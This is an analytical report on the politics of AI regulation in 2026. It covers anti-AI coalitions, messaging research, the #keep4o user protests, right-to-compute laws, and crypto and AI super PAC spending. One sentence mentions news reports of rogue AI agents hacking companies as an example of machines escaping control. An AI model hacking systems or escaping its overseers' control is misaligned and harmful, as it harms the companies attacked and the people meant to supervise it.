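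Unions could contribute most at election time. The teachers' union has about 1.8 million members and SAG-AFTRA about 160,000, and American unions routinely endorse candidates and get their members to vote. National Nurses United, the largest nurses' union, was a partner in Irreplaceable's walkout. But these unions choose whom to support mainly over pay, public funding and labor law, so a candidate with a good record on those issues could probably oppose AI rules and still win their endorsement. *The Fight Against Big Tech's AI Takeover Must Continue Past the Midterms* (McCoy, 2026) presents labor struggles as a model for opponents of AI, and providing that model may be the unions' more immediate contribution.

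Groups of bereaved parents are small but have a strong claim on politicians' attention. David's Legacy Foundation, which a Texas family started after their son's suicide, and Parents RISE! both endorsed the declaration. Encode, which began as a student organization, connects child safety to the regulation of advanced models and co-sponsored California's 2025 law on disclosure by AI developers. Elected officials are responding to this concern. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. Child safety appeals to both parties, but a lawsuit over how a chatbot treats teenagers may not lead to rules for testing more powerful systems.

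Artists and writers object mainly to companies training models on their work and then competing with them. By June 2026 their opposition was moving from social media into organized campaigns over copyright, jobs and creative control, according to International Business Times UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* (2026). Three picture-book authors and illustrators joined the February march in London. PauseAI has struggled to recruit artists and writers. It once advertised in a Facebook group of about 80,000 opponents of AI-generated art and got no response.

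Religious and family conservatives could make the movement harder for Republicans to dismiss. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical to AI and human dignity. The Institute for Family Studies is a conservative research organization, though it has no mass membership to turn out to vote. Irreplaceable had no comparable conservative partner for its walkout. Its 18 partners included the Women's March, Schools Drop ICE and the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group. Republicans who worry about AI might not want to march with these groups.

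Local opponents of data centers have had the most success with voters, winning nearly all of the 2026 ballot measures and several recalls. But many could stop campaigning once the company proposing their local data center withdraws.

### Can they agree on what to restrict?

The groups all want limits on AI, but very different laws could satisfy their supporters. The rules below are plausible examples rather than official demands.

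| Concern | A rule that might satisfy it | Effect on the most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or loss of control | Treaty against building more powerful systems | Stops their development |
| Child safety | Age limits and liability for chatbots | Covers only products that children use |
| Jobs | Bargaining rights over automation | Little or none |
| Creative work | Permission and payment for training data | Makes training more expensive |
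| Family and religious values | Limits on AI companions | Little or none |
| Local construction | Bans, or conditions on power and water | May slow training if companies can't build elsewhere |

The February march in London brought several of these concerns together. PauseAI organized it with Pull the Plug, which campaigns mainly against harm from existing AI products, and Assemble, which wants panels of ordinary citizens to make more political decisions. According to Transformer, marchers often brought up data centers and water use. Da Rui and Fournes report that, in a discussion after the march, people who had come because of present harms ended up supporting an AI pause. This is only weak evidence that a coalition could form, because the organizers are describing a discussion they arranged, and the audience was self-selected.

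PauseAI and Pull the Plug held their next big demonstrations separately. PauseAI rallied on November 21, and Pull the Plug joined the environmental group Extinction Rebellion on December 5 in a march that drew hundreds. In *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, Pull the Plug objected to misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage, and did not mention extinction. Supporters could join a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc. These blocs help attract existing activists, but they also present AI as one more subject of left-wing protest.

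Even within PauseAI, people disagree about priorities. A director of its Australian branch estimated that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other grievances. The branch tries to steer conversations with politicians back to extinction. Grace (2026), in *Memo: Firebell*, proposed a different solution, in which people would join her group by endorsing a statement that AI poses a dire threat to humanity and would then be asked only to spread the word. Such a narrow statement should keep the group from drifting to other issues, though it would also exclude most of the artists and neighbors.

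Some of the disputes are personal. PauseAI US's director publicly berates people who work at AI companies, and some safety advocates who cooperate with the companies have come under attack. One of them complained in reply to da Rui and Fournes that PauseAI had done nothing about it. A PauseAI US employee answered that the director was right to criticize people who join AI companies, because the work is morally wrong. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, a PauseAI leader complained that effective altruists, whose movement has long funded AI safety research, stayed away from protests and then cited the small crowds as a reason to dismiss a pause. These quarrels probably matter less to voters than to donors, on whom small groups depend heavily.

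Critics of PauseAI's plan worry that politicians or companies could capture a larger movement and use public anger to pass rules that protect the leading developers from competition. Da Rui and Fournes reply that a single clear demand makes this harder, because members can see when someone has replaced it.

### Should organizers start with concrete harms?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that organizers should begin with harms people can picture, such as losing a job or a child's dependence on a chatbot. They argue that extinction warnings fail because people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth (which makes forecasts of rapidly improving AI feel unrealistic), and engage less with dangers that have no connection to their own lives.

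Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people. Those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, and those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The Social Change Lab likewise found extinction the least mobilizing theme in a trial in Britain. Online searches for "AI extinction" also stayed very low after prominent scientists and executives signed a warning about it in 2023, while searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025 after news coverage of a teenager's suicide following conversations with a chatbot.

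The strategy still aims to reduce catastrophic risk. Trippenbach and colleagues expect mobilization over everyday harms to make AI a bigger political issue, which would then create demand for structural rules that also reduce the worst dangers. PauseAI's campaign "AI is not just coming for your job" similarly uses worries about employment to start a conversation about extinction.

The main objection is that demand for one kind of AI rule may not carry over to another. A parent who wins age checks on chatbots has no obvious reason to go on to campaign for tests of whether a model can help make a bioweapon. Legislators could also pass a popular child-safety law and tell voters they had dealt with AI. The law could then reduce public pressure over AI, much as concern about gun policy faded after the 2022 gun law.

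Message tests are also a limited guide to who will become a committed activist or single-issue voter, because they compare average responses and a voting bloc needs only a few percent of the public. A warning about extinction could fail to move most people and still produce more single-issue voters than a message about jobs that nearly everyone mildly likes. Existing relationships may matter more than either message. Da Rui and Fournes cite the sociologist Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in Mississippi in 1964. All the applicants believed in the cause, but those who went were more likely to know other participants and to have organized before. On that evidence, a union branch or a church might recruit better than a stranger with a well-tested message.

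In September 2026, tens of thousands of people joined a group devoted to preventing extinction, which counts against the idea that extinction can't mobilize people but doesn't settle the argument. Foot also mentions news reports of rogue AI agents hacking companies, which gave people a concrete example of machines escaping control. The warnings came from people who built the technology, which made them easier to believe than another open letter. It may have taken the threat of extinction, the hacking reports and the insiders' warnings together to get people to join.

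Some groups that began with concrete harms later took up the larger danger. *Congress: Sponsor the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a petition from the environmental group Food & Water Watch, cited a greater than 10 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity. This supports Trippenbach and colleagues' hope that concern can spread from one harm to another. But a petition shows what an organization's staff wants, and its supporters may have signed because of water use.

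### How close is this to a voting bloc?

There is little evidence that members of these groups switch candidates over AI. In the earlier example, supporters of a safety rule needed about 1,500 people ready to switch in a district with 100,000 voters. If PauseAI's new supporters were spread evenly over Britain's 650 constituencies, each would have between 30 and 150 of them, and not all would change their vote. In the United States, just over 1,000 people had at one point committed to a proposed march on Washington against superintelligence, according to *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*. That is two or three people per congressional district.

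Even in a large union such as the teachers' union, which averages about 4,000 members per congressional district, more than a third of members would have to treat AI as decisive to reach 1,500. Humans in Control's focus on early primaries makes more sense for a small movement, because its votes count for more there.

The movement has organizations that could identify and mobilize single-issue AI voters, but they are at an early stage. PauseAI couldn't count how many supporters had taken part in its campaigns until it introduced Activoice. Unions already have membership lists, but they would have to put AI ahead of other issues to use them this way. Advocates of restriction also have super PACs, though their donors can't supply voters. Donors including tech workers and researchers backed candidates of both parties who favor safeguards, according to International Business Times' *AI Safety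 Advocates Are Spending Tens of Millions* (2026). Public First has money from Anthropic.

Politicians have begun to adopt the movement's demands, but it isn't clear that they are doing so out of fear of its voters. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI on September 3, before Coxon's warning, and Sanders wasn't up for election in 2026. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligent AI in October. The timing makes it more plausible that he was responding to public pressure, though a progressive candidate might have taken that position anyway.

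A campaign called *No AI money in politics* tries to make candidates' positions easier to see by asking them to reject funding from Leading the Future and condemn its goals. Candidates lose nothing by rejecting the funding, because Leading the Future can't give them money, but condemning its goals could provoke hostile advertising. If a candidate in a competitive race condemned them after hearing from constituents, that would be better evidence that politicians fear these voters than most of the bills and pledges so far.

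Humans in Control thinks it is too early to judge its progress. It wants to know whether volunteers stay, take responsibility and build teams that continue without staff direction. If they do, candidates in the early primary states should be hearing about AI regularly from the same people by 2027.

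## Is an organized movement for open access to AI forming?

There is little sign of an organized movement for open access to AI outside the companies and investors that would profit from it. Open-weight developers campaigned against a California bill in 2024, and ChatGPT users protested in 2025 and 2026 when OpenAI withdrew a model they were attached to, but neither campaign produced a group that endorses candidates or turns out voters. The best-known electoral organization favoring light regulation is Leading the Future, which has donors but no members.

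### Open-weight developers and the fight over SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than $100 million and more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, test whether a model could help cause mass casualties or comparable damage, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the model down.

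Open-weight developers objected that nobody can shut down a model once strangers have copied it onto their own computers. They also feared that a company would be liable for what those strangers did after altering the model. To meet some of these complaints, Wiener limited the bill's shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control and shifted responsibility for a retrained model to anyone who spent more than $10 million retraining it. In August he also dropped the threat of perjury charges and the plan for a new state agency.

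Meta, Google, OpenAI and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed California's SB 1047, and the startup investor Y Combinator organized a letter against it from more than a hundred founders. Well-known academics such as Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng argued that the bill would hurt open research. Eight California Democrats in the US House asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. The legislature passed it anyway, and Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how dangerously people used them.

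Hardly any of the individual developers who opposed SB 1047 would have had to obey it. They worried that Meta and others would stop publishing models for them to build on. That was a real grievance, but they depended on those companies for models, and the companies also supplied most of the lobbying and organization. The outcome also shows little about voters, because most legislators, who had elections ahead of them, supported the bill, while the governor who vetoed it could not run for a third term.

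Open-weight developers have had less to fight since then. A federal review in 2024 recommended monitoring open-weight models instead of restricting them, and the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan encouraged their release. California's narrower 2025 law mainly required large developers to disclose information and drew much less opposition. The potential constituency is large, since Hugging Face, the main site for sharing these models, has millions of users worldwide. But downloading a model requires no political commitment, and these users have no prominent membership organization that grades candidates.

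### Who is behind "right to compute" laws?

Right-to-compute laws come closest to turning open access into a legal principle. Montana passed the first, and Governor Greg Gianforte signed it on April 16, 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *Senate Bill 212* (2025). The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires any government action that restricts the private use of computing for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". American courts apply a similar test, called strict scrutiny, to many laws that restrict speech. Most economic regulation only has to be a reasonable way to pursue a legitimate aim.

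The act defines computing broadly, to include analog tools, sensors and networks as well as AI. A county that capped the size of computing facilities might have to show that no milder rule would be enough. The act also lists aims that count as compelling, including fighting fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and stopping nuisances that data centers create. A modest safety rule requires anyone who uses an AI system to control critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy. An earlier version required the ability to shut such systems down, but legislators softened the rule before passage, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*.

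In practice, the act mostly affects counties, towns and state agencies. Montana's legislature could still require developers to test their models and exempt that rule from the act, because an ordinary statute can't stop a later legislature from passing another one. The act doesn't change federal law or protect users when a company withdraws a product.

Ordinary computer users had little visible part in creating the act. Pluribus News reported that the bill came from the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank in Montana whose board includes the bill's sponsor, Senator Daniel Zolnikov. It built on a 2023 "right to mine" law for cryptocurrency. According to Morabito in the *State AI Policy Toolkit* (2026), published by the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), the act then helped inspire an ALEC model bill. ALEC is a conservative group with more than 2,000 state legislators as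 members. It accepts money from businesses, and the task force that vetted the model bill brings legislators together with private industry. Western Montana News named two technology ventures, Haltia.AI and the ASIMOV Protocol, as supporters of a wider right-to-compute campaign.

Other states have been slower to follow than this network's reach might suggest. The table combines MultiState's account of Arizona with *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI*, a tracker from the Local Solutions Support Center (LSSC), which defends the powers of local government. Most of the bills the tracker lists under this heading draw on ALEC's model.

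| State | Measure | Outcome or status |
|---|---|---|
| Montana | SB 212 | Law since April 2025 |
| Arizona | HB 2342, protecting only computing at home from local rules | Law since 2025 |
| New Hampshire | CACR6, a constitutional amendment | Failed |
| New Hampshire | HB 1124 | Passed the House, then stalled in the Senate in May 2026 |
| Ohio | HB 392 | Pending but not moving in late April 2026 |
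| South Carolina | H 4657 | Pending but not moving in late April 2026 |
| Virginia | HB 1521 | Pending but not moving in late April 2026 |

New Hampshire legislators seem to have felt little pressure from voters over HB 1124, the state's right-to-compute bill. A House committee backed it 15–0 in March 2026, and in May a Senate committee voted 5–0 to send it for further study, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026). ALEC's lobbying arm, ALEC Action, had urged its passage in *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute*. If legislators had expected a bloc of voters to punish them, the two committees would probably not have voted unanimously in opposite directions within ten weeks.

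Opposition to data centers has made right-to-compute bills harder to pass. Critics quoted in Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* warned that large corporations would benefit most. If a law like Ohio's HB 392 had been in force, the Ohio cities that banned data centers in November might have had to defend the bans in court. Legislators are also losing interest in encouraging data center construction, according to a Tech Policy Press analysis of recent state and federal bills. A narrower right to run models at home, like Arizona's, would avoid most of this conflict, but few governments have tried to restrict home use, so few people have had reason to demand it.

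### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

The most visible protest by ordinary AI users concerned GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model that many people found unusually warm. OpenAI removed it on August 7, 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but restored it for paying users within days because of an outcry. On January 29, 2026, the company announced that it would retire the model for good on February 13.

The protesters were loud and persistent, but not numerous. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) found that 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from the first nine days came from 381 accounts. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag through March 2026, in 38 languages and from 6,270 accounts, or about ten per account. A petition drew more than 22,000 signatures, according to RazomUA's *Over 22,000 signatures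 to keep GPT‑4o*. That would be about 50 people per congressional district if every signer were American, and the range of languages in the posts suggests that many were not.

OpenAI (2026) justified retiring GPT-4o by saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. The protesters called this figure misleading because most of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million users had free accounts and couldn't choose the model. But 0.1 percent of 800 million is about 800,000 people. Fewer than 1 percent of that number posted under the hashtag, and fewer than 3 percent signed the petition.

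Lai found that 27 percent of the early posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar, while 13 percent described depending on it for work. In its *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026), the #keep4o movement demanded that OpenAI restore access to the model, publish its text-only weights and apologize, and threatened a mass cancellation of subscriptions. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that users were planning demonstrations at the company's San Francisco headquarters. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (2026) that others were trying to build their own replacements.

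Despite the protests, OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on schedule and then retired the GPT-5.1 models on March 11, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI said that feedback from the protesters in 2025 had shaped the personality of later models, which probably made it easier to refuse their demands the second time.

They directed nearly all of their anger at the company. About half of the posts Wu could interpret made an explicit demand. Of those, 46 percent asked OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42 percent asked for access to GPT-4o, and 20 percent asked for more control over which model to use. Only 3.5 percent asked for long-term preservation or independent use, a category that included open weights. Wu had no category for new laws or elections, and the category for other specific demands held 1.4 percent. The coding is provisional,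 since an AI model did it and Wu has so far tested only part of it against a human coder, but the errors would have to be very large to hide an election campaign.

The protesters did ask the Federal Trade Commission and the Senate banking committee to investigate OpenAI for deceiving customers, which is a request for more regulation. Many of them also objected when ChatGPT began moving emotional conversations to other models as a safety measure, so they might oppose a law requiring such switching. But they might equally support a law requiring companies to give a year's notice before retiring a model. If they ever vote on AI, their votes could help either side.

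The press release also overstates Lai's findings. It says that rights-based protest rose from 14.9 to 51.6 percent when people lost their choice of model, and that these people were twice as likely to join the resistance. Everyone in Lai's sample had already posted under the protest's hashtag, so the data can't show who joins. The result also came from counting words, and people who complain about losing a choice are likely to mention their rights. Lai reported an association and warned against treating it as causal.

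### Workers, small firms and patients

People who depend on AI for work or health have more at stake than most users, but there is even less evidence that they have organized. The #keep4o campaign made the most direct attempt to represent disabled users. In its survey of 604 people, 79 percent of those who used GPT-4o as an accessibility aid said automatic switching between models had made it harder or impossible to use. The respondents were already attached to the model, so the result is weak evidence about disabled people in general. Still, the survey identified people whom this safety measure had personally disadvantaged, and established disability organizations could take up their case if a law had the same effect.

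Small firms have had more success. Colorado passed a law in 2024 to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions, such as hiring. Businesses and universities complained about the cost of compliance, and legislators postponed the law until June 2026. Morabito presents Colorado as a warning to other states and argues that such rules protect large companies from "Little Tech", a phrase he takes from Andreessen Horowitz. Firms that only buy AI tools may see regulation differently, since a testing law for the largest developers would cost them little directly and they might welcome being able to hold a developer responsible for a faulty product.

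Workers who rely on AI have no obvious organization of their own. Large unions mostly want protection from automation, and a programmer or translator may use AI every day while fearing that it will take their job.

Patients are harder to organize, because those who might benefit most from AI don't yet know it. A person who will need an AI-designed drug in ten years has no reason to oppose a testing law today. AIDS activists who demonstrated outside the Food and Drug Administration in 1988 knew which disease they had and which agency was delaying treatment. Patients would be in a similar position if a regulator restricted a medical AI tool they were already using.

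### Why haven't a billion users become a voting bloc?

More than a billion people use AI, far more than have ever joined a group trying to restrict it. Only a small share of them would need to base their vote on AI policy to affect elections. Puck's figures on AI use imply at most 46,000 regular users in a district with 100,000 voters, so the 1,500 switchers in the earlier example would be about one in thirty of those users.

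Most users don't have a strong reason to join a movement for open access to AI. If one chatbot gets worse, they can usually switch to another, and the laws now under debate would mostly place duties on developers. A user would rarely notice that a company had filed an incident report or paid an auditor. Krosnick argues that social identity helps make an issue important to people, and using AI gives them little of it. People generally use AI alone, often at an employer's request, and it has nothing like the clubs, shops and family traditions that help make gun ownership an identity.

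Many users are also uneasy about AI. GZERO Media cited a poll in which only 26 percent of voters viewed it positively, and the share who have tried it must be much higher. Someone can use a chatbot to write emails and still want the government to test more powerful models. Young adults worry less about AI and might be the easiest to recruit for open access, but they vote less often than older adults.

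### What if the government took a tool away?

People are more likely to organize when they lose something they already use. The GPT-4o protest fits that pattern, because the model had been available in ChatGPT for nearly 15 months when OpenAI first removed it. A law or government order that removed a popular tool would give users a similar grievance, and they could blame a politician for it.

In June 2026 the US government nearly provided such a test. President Trump issued a directive that blocked foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (O'Brien, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). Anthropic took both offline for everyone days after unveiling them. The administration also asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 (Stan, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, 2026). OpenAI chief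 executive Sam Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, 2026).

Ordinary users don't appear to have responded with any campaign comparable to #keep4o, though OpenAI objected that such government control should not become the long-term default. On June 26 the administration let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure providers, and OpenAI said it expected to release GPT-5.6 more widely within weeks.

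The muted response is weak evidence that users would accept stricter limits. After only a few days, almost nobody had built a routine around Fable 5. GPT-5.6 had never been publicly available, and older models still worked. People who objected also had no obvious candidate to support, because the limits came from an administration that otherwise favored light regulation, and few Democrats were campaigning to loosen them.

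TikTok offers a better guide to what happens when politicians threaten something people use every day. In March 2024, as Congress considered forcing the app's Chinese owner to sell it or face a ban, TikTok prompted its users to phone their representatives. The calls overwhelmed some offices, but a House committee approved the bill 50–0 the same day, and the full House later passed it 352–65. Some members took the company's visible role in organizing the calls as evidence of the influence they were worried about. In January 2025 the app went dark for about half a day. Trump, who believed it had helped him win young voters, then repeatedly postponed enforcement.

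TikTok's users got the app back without organizing as a bloc, because one powerful politician wanted their goodwill. AI users could benefit in the same way. AI companies might also copy TikTok's tactics by placing a message about a pending bill inside a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use. Legislators could then receive a great many calls, though they would have reason to doubt how many of the callers would vote differently because of the bill.

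The form of a safety rule therefore matters. A requirement to test models before release would delay tools that the public doesn't have yet, as the June limits mostly did. An order to withdraw a model after a year of use would affect people who had come to rely on it. Open-weight users would be the hardest to deprive of their models, since a ban on new releases would leave existing copies on their computers. Making it illegal to keep or share those copies would threaten the open-access supporters who are probably best able to organize online.

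## What has campaign money won for the crypto and AI industries?

Campaign money has probably helped the crypto industry get one law through Congress, but it has won the AI industry very little so far. Super PACs tied to the two industries spent about $250 million on the 2026 midterms, and most of what they spent on competitive races backed candidates who lost. Their record suggests how far an industry can get without voters who care about its cause.

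### How Fairshake worked in 2024

Fairshake is a super PAC whose main backers are the crypto exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and Andreessen Horowitz, the venture firm that also funds Leading the Future. Fairshake and its two affiliates, one for each party, spent about $130 million on the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes its method as building a huge fund, punishing candidates who favored regulation it opposed, and giving money to allies, or possible allies, in both parties.

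Fairshake punished only a few candidates, but it spent heavily to defeat them. It put about $10 million into defeating Katie Porter in California's Democratic-leaning Senate primary and about $40 million into helping Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, unseat Sherrod Brown, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Few voters would have rejected Porter or Brown for being hard on the industry, so Fairshake's advertisements hardly mentioned crypto. They attacked Porter over her campaign donors and promoted Moreno on subjects that Ohio voters cared about.

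The AI industry later copied this approach. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that a Leading the Future affiliate spent about $372,000 in a March 2026 Texas primary on an ad that called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned AI. Gober won the nomination.

Fairshake's rewards were smaller and went mostly to candidates who were likely to win anyway. After the 2024 election, it claimed that 91 percent of its candidates had won and took credit for Brown's defeat. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, called being anti-crypto "a good way to end your career" (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*).

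The evidence for that boast was thin. Porter finished third in a primary that Adam Schiff had been leading. Brown lost by less than four points while Donald Trump carried Ohio by about 11, so a national swing could explain his defeat without Fairshake's spending. The $40 million may still have made the difference in a race that close. Even without proof, the suspicion that Fairshake could defeat them too could be enough to influence how politicians voted on a crypto bill.

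### Did the money change what Congress did?

The crypto industry got its first major law within nine months of the 2024 election. The GENIUS Act sets federal rules for stablecoins, which are crypto tokens meant to hold the value of a dollar. It passed the Senate by 68 to 30 and the House by 308 to 122, and Trump signed it in July 2025. Lang and Price (2026) report in *Crypto's midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* that lawmakers the industry had helped elect in 2024 came together to pass it.

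The winning Senate candidates Fairshake spent the most to help in 2024 were Republican Bernie Moreno of Ohio and Democrats Ruben Gallego of Arizona and Elissa Slotkin of Michigan. All three voted for the GENIUS Act, but it would have had 65 votes without them, more than the 60 a contested Senate bill normally needs to get past a filibuster. Eighteen Democrats voted for it, and more than half of them hadn't been up for election in 2024. If Fairshake's money influenced those senators, it was because they feared or hoped for its spending in their next campaigns. Bargaining over the text also won votes, since the first attempt to bring up the bill had failed in May, when Democrats held out for changes.

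The House voted on similar crypto bills before and after the 2024 election. In May 2024 it passed a bill on market structure, which would settle which federal agencies regulate which crypto assets, by 279 to 136 with 71 Democrats in favor. In July 2025 it passed the bill's successor, the Clarity Act, by 294 to 134 with 78 Democrats in favor. The second bill received 15 more yes votes, 8 of them from Republicans. Fairshake already had its money and had spent against Porter before the first vote, so the threat of its spending could already have influenced that vote. Still, the comparison suggests that the industry had many supporters in the House before it helped elect new ones.

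A procedural vote to advance the Clarity Act then failed in the Senate, 49 to 50, on September 15, 2026 (Williams, *Trump-Backed Crypto Bill Crashes Into Senate Roadblock*, 2026). Most Democrats and a handful of Republicans opposed the bill (CBS News, *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*, 2026). Trump's own crypto businesses probably made it harder for Democrats to support a bill he wanted.

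This vote is the best evidence against the idea that crypto money controls Congress. Bouton and colleagues found that senators yield to intense voters mainly when their own elections are near, and a threat of hostile advertising should also be strongest then. Yet Democrats blocked the bill seven weeks before the midterms, when the crypto committees probably had more than $100 million left. Raw Story's *Panicked crypto bros lash out against familiar foe* (2026) reported that days after the vote, Fairshake committed $30 million against Brown, who was running to return to the Senate. Brown wasn't in the Senate for the vote, so the senators who had blocked the bill mostly went unpunished.

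In mid-November, supporters were still trying to pass the CLARITY Act before the new Congress begins in January. Daodu (2026), in *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, reports that Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, argued that the bill now closed a loophole on tokens that Democrats had complained about. Lang and Price expect the new Democratic majorities to investigate the industry's ties to Trump.

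### Does crypto have voters of its own?

The crypto industry has tried to organize crypto owners as well as raise campaign money. Coinbase launched an advocacy group for them, Stand With Crypto, in 2023, and by 2025 it claimed more than two million supporters. The group grades politicians on their crypto record and endorses candidates.

Two million people would average about 4,600 per congressional district. To supply the 1,500 switchers in the earlier example, about one in three would have to let crypto decide their vote. That share is unlikely, since joining takes only an online form. The group's endorsements don't show that its members can swing a race either. White found that 32 of the 39 candidates it endorsed in 2024 were incumbents, and 27 had at least a 90 percent chance of winning.

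Surveys paid for by the industry suggest a larger bloc. In the spring of 2024 Digital Currency Group, a crypto investment company, reported a Harris poll in which about one in five voters in six battleground states called crypto a major election issue. That is a larger share than the 17 percent of adults who told Pew the same year that they had ever invested in, traded or used crypto. A Federal Reserve survey put the share who had used it during the year at 8 percent. Some of the voters in the Harris poll no doubt care about crypto because they want it restricted, and many others were probably agreeing with a pollster that an issue on a list mattered.

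No published survey seems to have included a version of Gallup's abortion question for crypto owners. Polls in 2024 found that owners leaned toward Trump, but owners were disproportionately young men, many of whom had other reasons to support him. Fairshake paid for ads about issues other than crypto, which suggests that its strategists didn't count on these voters. If they had believed that millions of people would vote on crypto, they would presumably have told them which candidates opposed it.

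### Who funds the AI super PACs?

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in 2026, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White and cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of the money came from two rival networks, each with one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna, were also among its biggest donors. The group wants light regulation under national rules that override state laws. By April 2026, it said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

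Public First set out to counter it. This network wants stronger safeguards and opposes preemption of state laws unless Congress replaces them with adequate federal protections. Anthropic gave $20 million to an associated nonprofit, Public First Action, in February 2026, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. But using that money for other work frees up other donors' money for campaigning, and the nonprofit doesn't have to name its donors, so it's hard to tell whose money paid for the ads.

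The two networks agree on more than their fight suggests. Both accept some guardrails and want to protect children online. They disagree mainly over preemption, on which the AI Policy Institute's poll found half of voters in the middle. The contest is also partly a commercial rivalry, because OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers, staff and investors. Some voters may reasonably have seen two groups of rich companies fighting over rules for themselves.

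Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported that, outside these networks, Meta funded super PACs for state races and the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen started You Can Push Back, which supports AI regulation.

### What happened to Alex Bores?

New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, is safely Democratic, so the June primary effectively chose its next representative. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a law that requires AI companies to publish their safeguards and report safety incidents. In an early ad, the group warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores, and Larsen's group and others also spent money to support him.

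Micah Lasher won with 39 percent of the vote, and Bores came second, about 5,000 votes behind. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, campaigned on AI safety and supported a moratorium on data centers. On election night, he told the two companies that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

This result doesn't show how many people in the district would vote on AI alone. Voters who wanted strict AI rules could choose either of the two leading candidates without compromising on that issue, and those who wanted light rules gained little from Bores's defeat. Lasher was also the favorite and had $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg.

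Leading the Future could claim to have beaten its first target, but it didn't celebrate. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, which supports AI regulation, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks and that the backlash lifted him to within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin's account leaves out a simpler cause. Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by about two to one, and $15 million of friendly advertising could raise an unknown candidate's standing without any backlash. Both effects probably helped him, but the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

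Public First didn't get what it wanted either. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that Public First had hoped to say it elected "a vocal AI regulation champion". Brad Carson, the network's architect, called the loss a "tactical defeat" in an interview with the technology news site The Information. Still, the district got a representative who supports the same law as Bores, which is a good outcome for people who care more about the policy than about who gets credit.

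The two networks were reluctant to take on another such fight. They spent $50.7 million on primaries, more than 40 percent of it on Bores, but only $8.5 million on the general election by late October, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). Sledge, the article's reporter, calculated that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. He and the campaign finance experts he interviewed think the networks pulled back because the public had turned against AI.

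### South Carolina and the other November races

South Carolina was the main exception. According to Stan, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham, while White counted nearly $4.1 million in AI money. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called Graham "Data Center Darline" and won. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, thought the industry spent the money because it was desperate to keep allies, not because of any special commitment on Graham's part.

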